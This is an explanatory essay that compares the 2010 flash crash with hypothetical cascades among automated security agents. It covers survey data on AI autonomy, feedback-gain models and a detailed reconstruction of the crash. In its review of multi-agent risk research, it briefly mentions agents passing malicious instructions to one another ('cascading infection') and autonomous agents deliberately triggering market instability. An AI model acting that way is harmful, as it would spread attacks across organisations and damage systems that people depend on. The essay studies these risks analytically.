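# The 2010 Flash Crash and the Risk of Cascades Among Automated Security Agents

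## What the comparison claims

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and recovered within minutes while trading programs reacted to one another. AI researchers have since adopted this event, known as the flash crash, as a warning about software that acts faster than anyone can follow. One form of the warning concerns computer security. Many organisations run security agents, programs that detect suspected attacks and respond without waiting for a person. Newer ones use a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, to decide what to do. To limit an attack, an agent takes containment actions, such as isolating a machine, blocking an address, revoking a credential or cutting a connection. Because organisations share networks and suppliers, one agent's containment action can disturb systems that another agent guards. The fear is that this could start a cascade, in which one system's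 response causes others to respond, and their responses cause more.

A hypothetical example shows how a cascade might start. At two in the morning, a parts distributor's security agent detects a server copying large files and isolates it. The copying was a backup that an engineer had rescheduled, so the agent has mistaken harmless activity for an attack (a false positive). The server had been sending inventory figures to a car manufacturer every ten seconds, and these now stop. The manufacturer's own agent detects the interruption. Because intruders sometimes knock out a company's systems, it cuts the link to the distributor and revokes the distributor's credentials on a login service that a freight company runs for the whole supply chain. The distributor's other machines keep trying to log in. Hundreds of failed attempts within a few seconds look like password guessing, so the freight company's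 agent shuts down the login service. Forty more firms, each with its own security agent, then lose contact with one another.

Nobody has broken into anything in this story, and every agent has done what its owner configured it to do. Reconnecting the distributor's server would no longer help, because the later agents are reacting to other things. Whether such a chain could happen in reality depends on how many organisations let software act without approval, and on how often containment at one company looks like an attack to the next.

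### Security agents in 2026

Automatic containment is much older than language models. For decades, antivirus programs have quarantined files and firewalls have blocked addresses by fixed rules, without anyone approving each case. Researchers later proposed software that could choose from a wider range of actions. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023), the introduction to a book on the subject, describes an agent that runs on the system it defends, diagnoses an intrusion, plans a response and carries it out. At the time, response and recovery still depended largely on people.

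An earlier paper, *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (2019), describes a military scenario similar to the invented example. An agent called Blue-17 guards a single device. Its command node does not answer, so within seconds it asks two neighbouring agents for information. They receive the message, but their replies do not reach Blue-17. An attacker may have jammed the link or taken over the neighbours, or somebody may have isolated a machine on purpose, and it can be hard for the agent to tell these apart.

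The case for letting software act anyway rests on volume and speed. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that an enterprise receives more than 3,000 security alerts a day, and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts are never investigated. *Self-Healing by design* (2026) uses psychologists' distinction between fast and slow thinking to describe how the work is divided. The slow loop is the security operations centre, the team that gathers alerts and works through them in order, and the fast loop is automatic response. In the example, the distributor, the manufacturer and the freight company could all have had excellent slow loops, and the chain would still have finished before any of those teams started work.

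There are few good counts of how many organisations have handed fast security decisions to automated agents. The most useful come from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff and surveys them every year with vendor sponsorship. Its *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which drew 444 responses, found that 79% of security operations centres use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Much of the remaining use consists of individual analysts using a tool on their own initiative, which is very different from an agent disconnecting a supplier.

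*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) addresses automated action more directly. Of 536 respondents, 78% said that their organisation uses AI in its security strategy, up from 50% a year before, and 39% reported using it for automated incident response. Among organisations using AI, 7% described their deployment as fully autonomous, with very little oversight. That is roughly one in twenty of all respondents. When practitioners were asked where they have confidence in AI decisions that no person reviews, 37% chose incident response, but only 30% chose confirming that a threat is real. The gap is awkward because an AI that responds without review must first judge whether the threat is real.

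The vendor Darktrace reports a somewhat higher figure. In *Chapter 3*, the security operations part of its 2026 survey, 14% of security professionals let AI take some remediation actions independently, 70% let it act only with human approval, and 13% restrict it to recommendations. Darktrace sells software that responds to attacks on its own, so any bias would probably push the 14% upwards. Together with Bromiley's result, this suggests that between one in twenty and one in seven organisations let AI act alone in security, by their own account. Both figures probably undercount security agents in the wider sense, because simple automated rules can also contribute to a cascade but may not show up in a survey about AI. One example is a fixed rule that blocks an address after fifty failed logins.

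It is harder to establish which actions go ahead without approval. "Some remediation actions" could mean deleting one malicious email or taking a factory offline. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes that security teams decide this for each kind of action, using a table that records how much autonomy the AI has in each workflow, who is accountable for it and when the permission expires. A cautious team with such a table might let an agent quarantine files without approval but have a person decide whether to cut off partners. The hypothetical cascade requires several companies, at the same time, to have let their agents cut off partners without approval.

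Published laboratory work suggests similar restraint. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) describes CodeMender, a Google DeepMind system in which several AI agents find and repair flaws in software, then pass the repairs to human reviewers. It also describes the CAGE Challenges, in which defence agents have to coordinate to protect a simulated network, in one case with a different agent in charge of each zone.

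However, policy and practice both lean towards more autonomy. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers which found that 70% of organisations now let AI make decisions that needed human approval a year ago. Illumio is a security vendor and its question covered AI decisions of every kind, so the figure indicates little beyond the direction of change. The same survey found that only 49% can fully see and audit what their AI agents do, an ability that would be important for reconstructing a cascade.

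Such a cascade would start with a false positive. Bromiley found that 63% of practitioners had encountered significant shortcomings in AI detection and response, up from 45% in 2025, with false positives prominent among them. Only 17% track the false-positive rate as a formal metric, so most organisations could not say how often their own software produces one.

### Shared faults, bad signals and chains of responses

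In a common-cause failure, many systems fail together because they share a fault, without any of them reacting to another. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. Each machine failed because it had received the same file, and it would have failed even if every other machine had kept running. Such failures usually arise from monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same model, vendor, rule or data feed, so that their errors coincide.

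The spread of a bad signal works differently. Suppose a service that publishes lists of malicious addresses adds a harmless one by mistake, and a thousand subscribers block it. Here a false statement does travel between organisations, and some may pass it on. But the statement stays the same, the damage depends on how many people receive and believe it, and a correction can follow the same route. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a related but hostile process, "cascading infection", in which one AI agent passes malicious instructions to the next, much as a computer virus copies itself.

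In amplification through responses, each containment action produces the next piece of evidence. The distributor's agent created a real silence, which the manufacturer's agent detected. The manufacturer's agent reacted, and its reaction caused real login failures, which the freight company's agent detected. At every step, an agent drew a wrong inference from an accurate observation. Because nobody published a false report, there is no publisher who can issue a correction.

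These mechanisms call for different remedies. Staggered updates and a variety of vendors help against a shared fault, and checking a source helps against a bad signal. Neither remedy would have protected the supply chain in the example, where the companies might well have bought their agents from different vendors. But real incidents can combine the mechanisms. If all the firms had used the same product with the same threshold for silence, their agents would have been more likely to react to the same disturbance, and the monoculture would have made the amplification worse.

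How far amplification goes depends on the feedback gain, which is the average number of further responses that each response triggers. If every two containment actions trigger one more, the gain is 0.5, and a single mistaken action leads to an average of two actions in total, including the first. At a gain of 0.9, the average total is ten. Below 1, the chain always dies out. Above 1, it can grow until no systems are left to affect, although it may still die out early by chance. A disaster can be large even with a gain of zero, as in the CrowdStrike outage, where one computer's crash did not cause others to crash.

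Gain does not measure how quickly a cascade unfolds. With a gain of 2, the tenth round of responses contains about a thousand actions. If each round takes five seconds, the cascade reaches that round in under a minute. If a person needs half an hour to approve each action, it takes five hours, and the person may well refuse. The 70% of professionals in Darktrace's survey who require human approval therefore limit the speed of a cascade and, to the extent that their approvers really check the actions, its gain.

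### Orders, prices and liquidity

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted, each with a price and a quantity. A trading algorithm is a program that decides when to add an offer to the book and when to accept one. A large sale uses up the highest offers to buy first and then moves on to lower ones, so the price falls. How far it falls depends on liquidity, the amount traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. Some of that liquidity comes from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often, in fractions of a second, and hold only small positions. They can withdraw their offers almost instantly, and a sale of the same size then lowers the price more than it would have before.

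Other programs may take the lower price as a cue to sell. The price has the same role as silence and failed logins in the invented example, because it is a trace of one program's action that the next program responds to.

### Who draws the comparison

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the flash crash as their leading example of a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes part of its input. They see speed as the distinguishing feature of such a crash. They argue that competition forces firms to deploy agents that act much faster than the people overseeing them, and they expect more instability wherever fast agents become common. They also note that later research found high-frequency trading contributed to the crash but did not cause it. A footnote describes a different mechanism, in which agents with similar strategies may all sell at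 the same moment because they read the same signal. It adds that this problem could grow if a few AI models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. The paper discusses both mechanisms in connection with the flash crash, though the second is closer to a common-cause failure than to a feedback loop.

The argument concerns AI agents in general, though Hammond and colleagues do describe a defensive system that went wrong. In 2003 an automated US missile defence system shot down a British aircraft, although its operators had a minute to override it. Hammond and colleagues use the case to illustrate the danger of rigid commitments, and it did not involve a second system responding to the first. Their remedies include enforced pauses in the interaction between systems, modelled on the trading halt, an automatic pause in trading when a price moves too far or too fast.

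Schroeder de Witt and colleagues take the case study from Hammond and colleagues and put it under the heading "Cascade Attacks", next to computer worms and malicious behaviour that spreads through networks of AI agents. This placement changes its meaning, because a worm copies itself, whereas the trading programs of 2010 passed no code to one another. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also predict that autonomous agents would probably be better than trading algorithms at exploiting such instability, and might even trigger it deliberately. Unlike Hammond and colleagues, they discuss at some length defensive agents that monitor traffic together, cross-check anomalies, and quarantine breaches. But this discussion is in other parts of the paper, where the danger they see in fast defence is an arms race between states, with decisions made in fractions of a second.

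Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) cite the crash in a 2025 essay as a precedent for "interaction problems between AI systems". They list it under technical failures of communication and coordination, which is slightly odd, because rival trading programs had no joint task to coordinate. Defensive agents appear in a separate scenario, in which two states deploy offensive and defensive cyber agents against each other. The attacking agent learns that aggression works, the defending agent learns that active defence works better than passive defence, and the exchange escalates. Each response prompts another, as in the supply chain, but here the two sides really are adversaries, and an outside observer could at least identify the attack.

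The framework that Reid and colleagues wrote for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources explicitly covers agents that cross organisational boundaries. In their main example, an insurer or energy retailer lowers its price a little, a large population of customers' agents switches to it at once, the seller raises its price in response, and the agents all move on to the next provider. They cite the flash crash, with algorithmic trading as a contributor, to show that loops of this kind can end in a crash, and argue that AI agents make such speed and scale possible outside high-frequency trading. Their argument does not involve defensive agents, but one of their concepts, the "population-scale monitoring gap", fits the supply chain better than anything in the other three texts. It describes an organisation that has full visibility into its own agents but cannot observe the wider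 pattern in which they take part. The distributor could have had perfect logs of its own agents and still missed that pattern.

These statements are not fully independent of one another. Schroeder de Witt also co-wrote the report by Hammond and colleagues, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published, and the same foundation funded the SIPRI essay. Their agreement is weak evidence that the comparison holds, although it shows that researchers in several fields find the comparison natural.

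Other papers draw different lessons from the crash. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which deals with AI in finance, calls it a cascade because participants that behaved correctly given their inputs amplified a shock that none of them had caused alone. The invented example fits that description exactly, with containment in place of selling. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control because, although prices collapsed in minutes, the move to automated trading had taken years of small steps. This argument applies fairly easily to security, given how quickly Bromiley's respondents have adopted AI.

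The published account closest to the supply-chain story is fictional. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay from late 2025 on the website of the security writer Bruce Schneier, imagines a cascade in July 2028 that begins when a minor bug takes down a large internet provider. Its customers' agents automatically start up servers at other cloud companies, whose own agents treat the flood of requests as a possible cyberattack, lock out new customers and slow down existing ones. Firms fall back on their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. The essay compares the result to a flash crash that could spread through every networked system, with each agent "doing exactly what it's meant to". Unlike the four research texts, it includes a mistaken defensive response in the chain of events it compares to the crash.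 The cascade requires every step to happen, and the essay doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

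## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4% from the previous day's close when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, was down about 1,010 points, or 9%, on the day, according to *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), published four days later by CME Group, which owns the main futures exchange.

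The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash together. Their staffs' final report, dated 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*), uses trading records and interviews with large trading firms. It also draws partly on *The Flash Crash*, early work by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), who had records identifying the account behind every trade in the futures market where the trouble started. Economists have since disputed how much weight the report gives to each cause. The times below are Eastern, an hour ahead of the exchange's clocks in Chicago.

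### The market before the sale

That futures market trades a contract called the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The buyer of one E-mini gains $50 for every point the index rises and loses $50 for every point it falls, and the reverse is true for the seller. A fund that owns shares can therefore sell E-minis as insurance, because the sold contracts gain roughly what the shares lose when the market falls. The E-mini trades only on CME's electronic platform, as Kirilenko and colleagues explain in the journal version of their paper. Everyone can see the orders waiting near the current price but not who placed them, so traders cannot tell whether heavy selling comes from a fund insuring its shares or from someone who has learned bad news.

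Investors can also trade the index on the stock market through SPY, an exchange-traded fund. Traders called arbitrageurs keep its price close to the E-mini's by buying whichever is cheaper and selling whichever is more expensive. If the E-mini falls first, they buy E-minis and sell SPY or the underlying shares, so the fall spreads to the stock market within moments.

Greece's debt crisis was worsening on 6 May, and at about 1 p.m. the euro started to drop sharply against the dollar and the yen. Around the same time, the New York Stock Exchange's automatic pauses in trading of individual shares, called Liquidity Replenishment Points, became much more frequent than usual. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%, and a widely watched index of expected volatility was up 22.5% since the morning.

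Liquidity had also fallen. Early in the morning, traders had placed offers to buy nearly $6 billion of E-minis. By 2:30 p.m., offers to buy totaled only $2.65 billion, a fall of 55%. Offers to buy SPY fell less, from about $275 million to $220 million.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The order was larger than all the buy orders then waiting in the market combined, though well below the total waiting that morning. Waiting orders somewhat understate how much the market can absorb, because new buy orders normally arrive as old ones are filled, and a sale of this kind relies on them. In the previous twelve months, only two single-day sales of E-minis had been at least as large.

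The same fund group had made one of those two sales, but had handled it quite differently. Its staff had entered some orders by hand over a day and used several programs that took account of price, time and volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. On 6 May the group used a single program that aimed to sell, each minute, 9% of the volume traded in the minute before, "without regard to price or time". The program had no minimum price or duration.

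Officials told the New York Times that the seller was Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. According to the newspaper's story, quoted in Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), Barclays Capital supplied the program but Waddell & Reed chose the settings. Waddell & Reed said it had sold because it feared that Europe's crisis would spread to the United States.

### From 2:32 to the halt

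At first the market absorbed the contracts without much strain. Some went to investors who wanted to keep them, some to arbitrageurs and some to high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues classified only 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, but those accounts made up more than a quarter of the day's E-mini volume. Over the four days the researchers studied, their combined position never much exceeded 4,000 contracts, long or short, so the group could pass contracts from a seller to a later buyer but could not hold the 75,000 contracts being sold.

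The high-frequency traders built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts and then began to reduce it. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, meaning they accepted whatever offers to buy were available instead of waiting for buyers to come to them. They were now selling alongside the fund's program. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes, and SPY also fell about 3% because arbitrageurs were buying E-minis and selling shares.

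In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the market's total volume, but together they bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly trading with one another, which the regulators' staffs called a "hot potato" effect. The price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds. Offers to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

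Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their exposure sold a net total of more than 80,000 E-mini contracts, about 35,000 of them through the fund's program. Investors who were increasing their exposure bought only about 50,000. The remaining 30,000 were several times what the high-frequency traders and ordinary market makers together were willing to hold. Most went to other short-term traders, including arbitrageurs, who could accept more E-minis because they were selling shares at the same time. The arbitrageurs' trades moved selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

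At 2:45:28, when buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, CME's computers stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. CME had designed this safeguard, Stop Logic, for stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Stop orders alone can cause a small cascade, because each sale lowers the price and can trigger the next order. Stop Logic halts trading when stop orders would push trades outside a set range around the current price. For the E-mini, the range was 6 index points either way, a little over half a percent at that afternoon's prices.

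During the five seconds, traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but none could be executed. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 with an auction like the one that opens each trading day, which set a new starting price from the accumulated orders. Prices then steadied, and the E-mini soon began to climb, followed by SPY.

According to the regulators' staffs, selling pressure eased during the halt and more buyers appeared. CME Group said that the safeguard had arguably "worked very well", though CME had an interest in that conclusion. The halt probably helped, since it came in the same second as the day's low, but one episode is not enough to show whether buyers would have returned without it.

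The fund's program had sold slightly less than half of its contracts by 2:45, at an average of around 2,600 a minute. It sold the remaining 40,000 or so by about 2:51, at roughly 7,000 a minute, while prices were rising rapidly. This faster selling did not stop the recovery, because buyers had returned. The program had done far more harm earlier, when it was selling more slowly but there were almost no buyers.

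### Volume without buyers

Tying sales to volume is normally cautious. A seller who accounts for only 9 of every 100 contracts is unlikely to dominate the market, and a busy market usually has plenty of buyers. Lehalle (2013), who ran quantitative research at a brokerage firm, notes in *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* that 9% was not an unusual setting and that programs often aimed for 20%.

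The 9% rule depends on volume being a good guide to liquidity, but on 6 May the two moved in opposite directions. CME Group counted 73,880 E-minis traded in the five minutes from 2:30, 161,723 in the next five and 247,653 in the five after that. At those volumes, the rule implies that selling rose from about 1,300 contracts a minute to about 4,500. Over the same 15 minutes, the value of offers to buy fell from $2.65 billion to $58 million.

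Part of the extra volume came from the program's own sales. For example, the fund might sell one contract to a high-frequency trader, who sells it to a second, who sells it to a third, who sells it to a pension fund that wants to keep it. The exchange records four trades, although only one contract has reached a buyer who will hold it. A minute later the program counts all four trades and sells another 0.36 of a contract because of them. If that amount is also resold several times, those trades add to the volume that the program counts in the following minute.

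A small model shows how far this can go. Let V(t) be the number of contracts traded in minute t, and let B be the number that would trade each minute without the program. Let m be the number of times that each contract from the program trades in all, including the first sale. In the next minute the program sells 0.09V(t) contracts, and those produce 0.09m × V(t) trades. The new volume is therefore

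V(t+1) = B + gV(t), where g = 0.09m.

Here g is the feedback gain, meaning that each contract traded in one minute leads to g more in the next. When g is below 1, volume approaches B/(1 − g), the level at which V(t+1) equals V(t). When g is 1 or more, volume keeps growing for as long as the program has contracts to sell. With a 9% target, g reaches 1 when m is 1/0.09, or about 11.1.

The table gives some results for a market that starts at its normal volume, B. Thirteen minutes is roughly the time between the start of the sale and the halt.

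| Times each contract trades (m) | Gain (g) | Volume after 13 minutes | Level at which volume settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.1 × B | 1.1 × B |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.8 × B | 1.8 × B |
| 8 | 0.72 | 3.5 × B | 3.6 × B |
| 10 | 0.90 | 7.7 × B | 10 × B |
| 12 | 1.08 | 24 × B | no limit |

Doubling the number of trades per contract from m = 5 to m = 10 raises the eventual volume from 1.8 to 10 times its normal level. The last two rows also show that a gain below 1 is less reassuring than it sounds. Volume eventually settles at a gain of 0.9 but not at 1.08, yet in the first few minutes it keeps rising in both cases, and someone watching the market could not easily tell them apart.

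The model is an illustration, because nobody measured m. Five-minute volume in the E-mini rose about 3.7-fold between 2:30 and 2:50. For the program alone to have caused that rise, each contract would have had to trade about eight times. The true number was probably lower, because other investors were also selling much more than usual, which raised B. It probably also changed from minute to minute.

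Lehalle's account of the crash helps explain why the gain would change. A market maker who buys futures from the program may not want the risk, and so sells a matching basket of shares. If another market maker buys those shares, it may hedge by selling futures, which returns the risk to the futures market. If long-term investors take a tenth of what is on offer each time the risk changes hands, 81% of every futures sale comes back as another futures sale, and each contract from the program trades about five times in total. If they take only a twentieth, it trades about ten times. The gain therefore rises as long-term investors leave, even though the program's settings have not changed.

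The program could therefore also have looked harmless in a test on a calm day. Kirilenko and colleagues found that volume per minute during the crash and recovery was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. At the earlier level, a 9% target would have spread the sale of the 75,000 contracts over roughly three hours, instead of the about 20 minutes it took on 6 May. A minimum price or a fixed cap on contracts per minute would have interrupted the loop, because neither depends on trading volume, which the program's own sales can inflate.

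### Firms that paused to protect themselves

When the E-mini turned upwards at 2:45, many individual shares were still falling. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, reached its low of $39.37 at 2:47:15, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54. Something other than the fund's program was driving these shares down, because the program was selling futures, not shares in either company, and it affected share prices through the index, which was already rising.

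The regulators' staffs found that trading firms' own precautions explained much of what happened. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved past a preset threshold, so that a person could check what was happening before the firm lost much money. The sudden fall in the indices pushed prices past those thresholds, and at about 2:45 p.m. automated systems at many firms paused.

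Traders and risk managers then had to decide whether to resume trading. They considered whether the prices were real or came from faulty data, how much their firm had gained or lost, whether it was close to its risk limits, and whether its systems could handle so many orders. They also worried that the exchanges might later cancel some of the trades. If a firm bought a share at $20 and sold it at $50, and the exchange cancelled only the purchase, the firm would have sold a share it did not own and might have to buy one at a higher price.

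A number of firms told the investigators that, because prices were falling across so many kinds of securities at once, they had suspected a "cataclysmic event" that they had not yet heard about. Arbitrage had in fact spread the selling pressure from one futures contract to hundreds of shares, and traders who saw only the falling prices could easily mistake them for the result of hundreds of separate pieces of bad news. On most days the firms' suspicion would have been reasonable, since such a broad fall usually does have a cause outside the market.

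The manufacturer's agent in the supply-chain example made a similar mistake when it took a partner's silence for an attack. In both cases the real cause was somebody else's automatic response, and the safest action for the observer was to disconnect. These pauses resemble what security agents do more closely than anything else that happened on 6 May. Unlike the fund's program and the high-frequency traders, which did damage by trading, the paused firms did damage by no longer providing something that others relied on. A containment action harms a company's partners in the same way.

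After making their checks, some firms resumed trading with a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, and others offered to trade smaller amounts. A significant number left the market completely. Those that switched to trading by hand could handle only some of the stocks they usually traded, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

Brokerage firms usually fill many small investors' orders themselves. Many firms now sent most or all of these orders to the exchanges, where the sell orders competed for the few remaining offers to buy. Falling prices also triggered small investors' stop orders, which added to the selling.

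The withdrawal was a cascade in the strict sense only if some firms left because others had. If every firm had set its system to pause after a 5% fall, they would all have left together, without reacting to one another. If half had chosen 5% and half 8%, the departure of the first half would have left fewer buyers, the same sales would have pushed prices down further, and the second half might have reached its threshold as a result.

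The first wave of pauses looks more like the case with a single threshold, because the firms were reacting to the same fall in the indices. It was therefore partly a common-cause failure. But after those firms had left, continued selling drove many shares far lower while the indices were rising, and the lower prices triggered more stop orders. By then, responses were clearly producing more responses. The investigators concluded that one firm's withdrawal may make little difference, but that a liquidity crisis can develop if many withdraw at the same time. This applies whether the firms are reacting to a common cause or to one another.

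The New York Stock Exchange's pauses may have caused a similar problem, because they applied only to its own trading. The exchange paused automatic trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and in Accenture at 2:46:10, but other exchanges continued to trade both shares. CME Group argued that orders then moved to exchanges that may have had fewer buyers. The timing is consistent with this for both shares, which reached their lows within the next two minutes. But shares in 3M, the third company in CME's account, hit their low of $67.98 at 2:45:47, almost five minutes before the New York pause, so diverted orders cannot explain that fall. CME also had a reason to look for the problem in the stock exchanges rather than in its own futures market.

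Information was also a problem. According to Lehalle, most participants followed a single combined feed of prices from all the exchanges, and the feed did not make clear that trading had frozen on some of them. The regulators' staffs did not regard delays in market data as the main cause of the crash. But the suspicion that its data might be false is enough to make a firm withdraw, and on 6 May many firms needed time to rule that out.

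These pauses were all meant to prevent harm, but they weren't coordinated like the five-second halt in the E-mini. CME stopped all trading in that market at once, let orders collect, and restarted trading through an auction. When a firm paused its own system, trading continued around it, and it had no common signal for when the others would return, so it could sensibly wait for another firm to go first. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues similarly recommend short halts followed by a coordinated reopening.

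The private pauses also suggest that human approval does not always make automation safer. The firms' systems withdrew automatically, but people had to review the situation before letting them resume. These reviews protected the firms, but the withdrawal lasted as long as they did, and many of the worst trades took place during those minutes. Human approval works best when it comes before an action that could hurt others, which in this case was the withdrawal.

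### Damage, recovery and cancelled trades

Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors traded about 2 billion shares for more than $56 billion, and over 98% of those shares changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 price.

The most extreme prices came from stub quotes. Market makers had to display both an offer to buy and an offer to sell at all times. A firm that did not want to trade could meet this requirement with a stub quote, a price so far from the market that nobody would normally accept it, such as one cent to buy or $100,000 to sell. Once only stub quotes remained, some orders to sell at the best available price went through at one cent, and some orders to buy went through at $100,000. Many of these orders came from small investors.

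The recovery was about as fast as the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues calculate that the E-mini lost 5.1% in the 13 minutes before the halt and gained 6.4% in the next 23. By about 3:00 most shares had returned to prices that reflected ordinary buying and selling, and by 3:08 the E-mini was close to its level before the drop. The main indices finished the day about 3% lower. The Dow never fell the 10% needed to trigger the first of the existing market-wide trading halts.

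That evening the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel every trade made at least 60% away from the stock's 2:40 price. This covered the penny trades in Accenture, but many trades made at a heavy loss stood. Lehalle puts Procter & Gamble at about $60 before its fall, so an investor whose stop order sold at the low of $39.37 received about a third less than the earlier price. The 60% rule did not cancel that sale, even if the share was worth far more again a few minutes later. CME cancelled no trades in its share-index futures.

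Many trading firms complained to the investigators about the 60% line and the way the exchanges had arrived at it, which they considered opaque. During the crash, a firm thinking of buying a share at a very low price could not know whether the exchanges would cancel the purchase that evening. If they did, and the firm had already sold the share to somebody else, it could be left with a loss. The prospect of cancellations therefore gave firms another reason to stay out of the market during the crash.

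## What caused the crash

The regulators' staffs attributed the crash mainly to a large, badly designed sale in a nervous market. Economists with more detailed records have since proposed other causes, and US authorities put part of the blame on an individual trader in London. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they involve different faults, which call for different precautions for security agents.

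### One sale in a thin market

In the official account, the main cause was one program that sold faster as trading volume rose. A security agent could have a similar fault if it isolated machines faster as it received more alerts, and each isolation set off alerts on other machines that relied on the isolated one. Its owner could find this fault by examining the agent alone, and a cap on isolations per minute would limit the damage.

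Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, checked the official account against the E-mini order book, using ten price levels on each side and millisecond timestamps. Most earlier researchers had looked only at completed trades. They conclude that the unsettled market and the way the fund sold together are enough to explain the crash. They also compare 6 May with 9 August 2011, when CME handled a record number of messages. Up to mid-afternoon the two days had similar trading rates, volatility and price movements, yet trading on 9 August stayed orderly. This suggests that market stress alone does not cause a crash, though the comparison uses only one other day, and some rules had changed in between.

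To show how a large sale could have such an effect, Aldrich and colleagues simulated a market with three traders and one asset. The first trader represents everyone except high-frequency firms and places or accepts orders at random. If the price has fallen by at least two steps over the last two turns, the other two traders sell to every buyer at the best price and then offer to trade one step lower. They do the opposite when the price rises. A run counts as a crash if the price moves by more than 5% within about a minute. To represent the fund's sale, the researchers raised the share of sales among the first trader's trades from 50% to 54% and tilted its waiting orders in the same way. The table shows how many of 100 runs crashed at each setting.

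| Chance that the ordinary trader acts on a given turn | Crashes, balanced market | Crashes, with extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 70% | 11 | 22 |
| 60% | 45 | 54 |
| 50% | 53 | 68 |
| 10% | 80 | 92 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100 |

In the balanced market, crashes rose from none to 45 in 100 when ordinary traders' share of turns dropped from 80% to 60%. The extra selling from the large sale never added more than 15 in 100. In this model, a shortage of ordinary traders matters more than the large sale, which differs in emphasis from the official account. The researchers did not intend the fast traders' rule to describe real firms accurately. It pushes any short trend further, so the rule itself causes some of the crashes.

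### Fast traders who behaved as usual

Kirilenko and colleagues had records from more than 15,000 accounts for 3 to 6 May, so they could see what real firms did. They first identified the intermediaries, accounts that buy and sell all day but keep only small holdings. To qualify, an account had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the first three days, hold end-of-day positions that averaged no more than 5% of its volume, and stay close to its end-of-day position from minute to minute. They called the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. They sorted the accounts using data from before the crash, so an account's behaviour during the crash could not affect its label.

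They then estimated how each group's holdings moved with prices, second by second:

Δy(t) = α + φΔy(t−1) + δy(t−1) + Σ βᵢΔp(t−i) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the number of contracts the group holds in second t, Δ means the change since the previous second, and p is the price. The sum runs from i = 0 to 20, so it covers price changes in the current second and the previous 20. The term ε(t) is what the equation does not explain. If β₀ is positive, the group tends to buy in seconds when the price rises and sell when it falls. On the three days before the crash, β₀ was positive for high-frequency traders and negative for market makers, who tended to buy as prices fell.

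Next, the researchers allowed every coefficient to take a different value during the crash. For high-frequency traders, only one coefficient differed significantly while prices were falling, and a joint test showed no significant change in the overall pattern, although the pattern for market makers did change. The two groups' combined holdings did not exceed 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, far too few to absorb the fund's sale.

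The finding that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour means that they responded to a given price movement much as they had before. Prices were moving far more than usual, so the same responses produced more selling. Their usual behaviour was also less helpful to a falling market than the word "intermediary" suggests. On the three earlier days they made about 34% of aggressive sales overall, but 55% of those among the last 100 contracts traded before the best buying price dropped. At the new, lower price their share fell to 15%. They were very good at selling to the last buyers at a price just before the best buying price fell, and they did much the same on 6 May.

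Two limitations call for caution. The falling phase lasted only about 800 seconds, so the test could have missed a modest change in behaviour. Kirilenko and colleagues also had no records of orders that never led to a trade, so their data would not directly show a firm withdrawing most of its offers to buy. The disappearance of such offers was a large part of the problem on 6 May.

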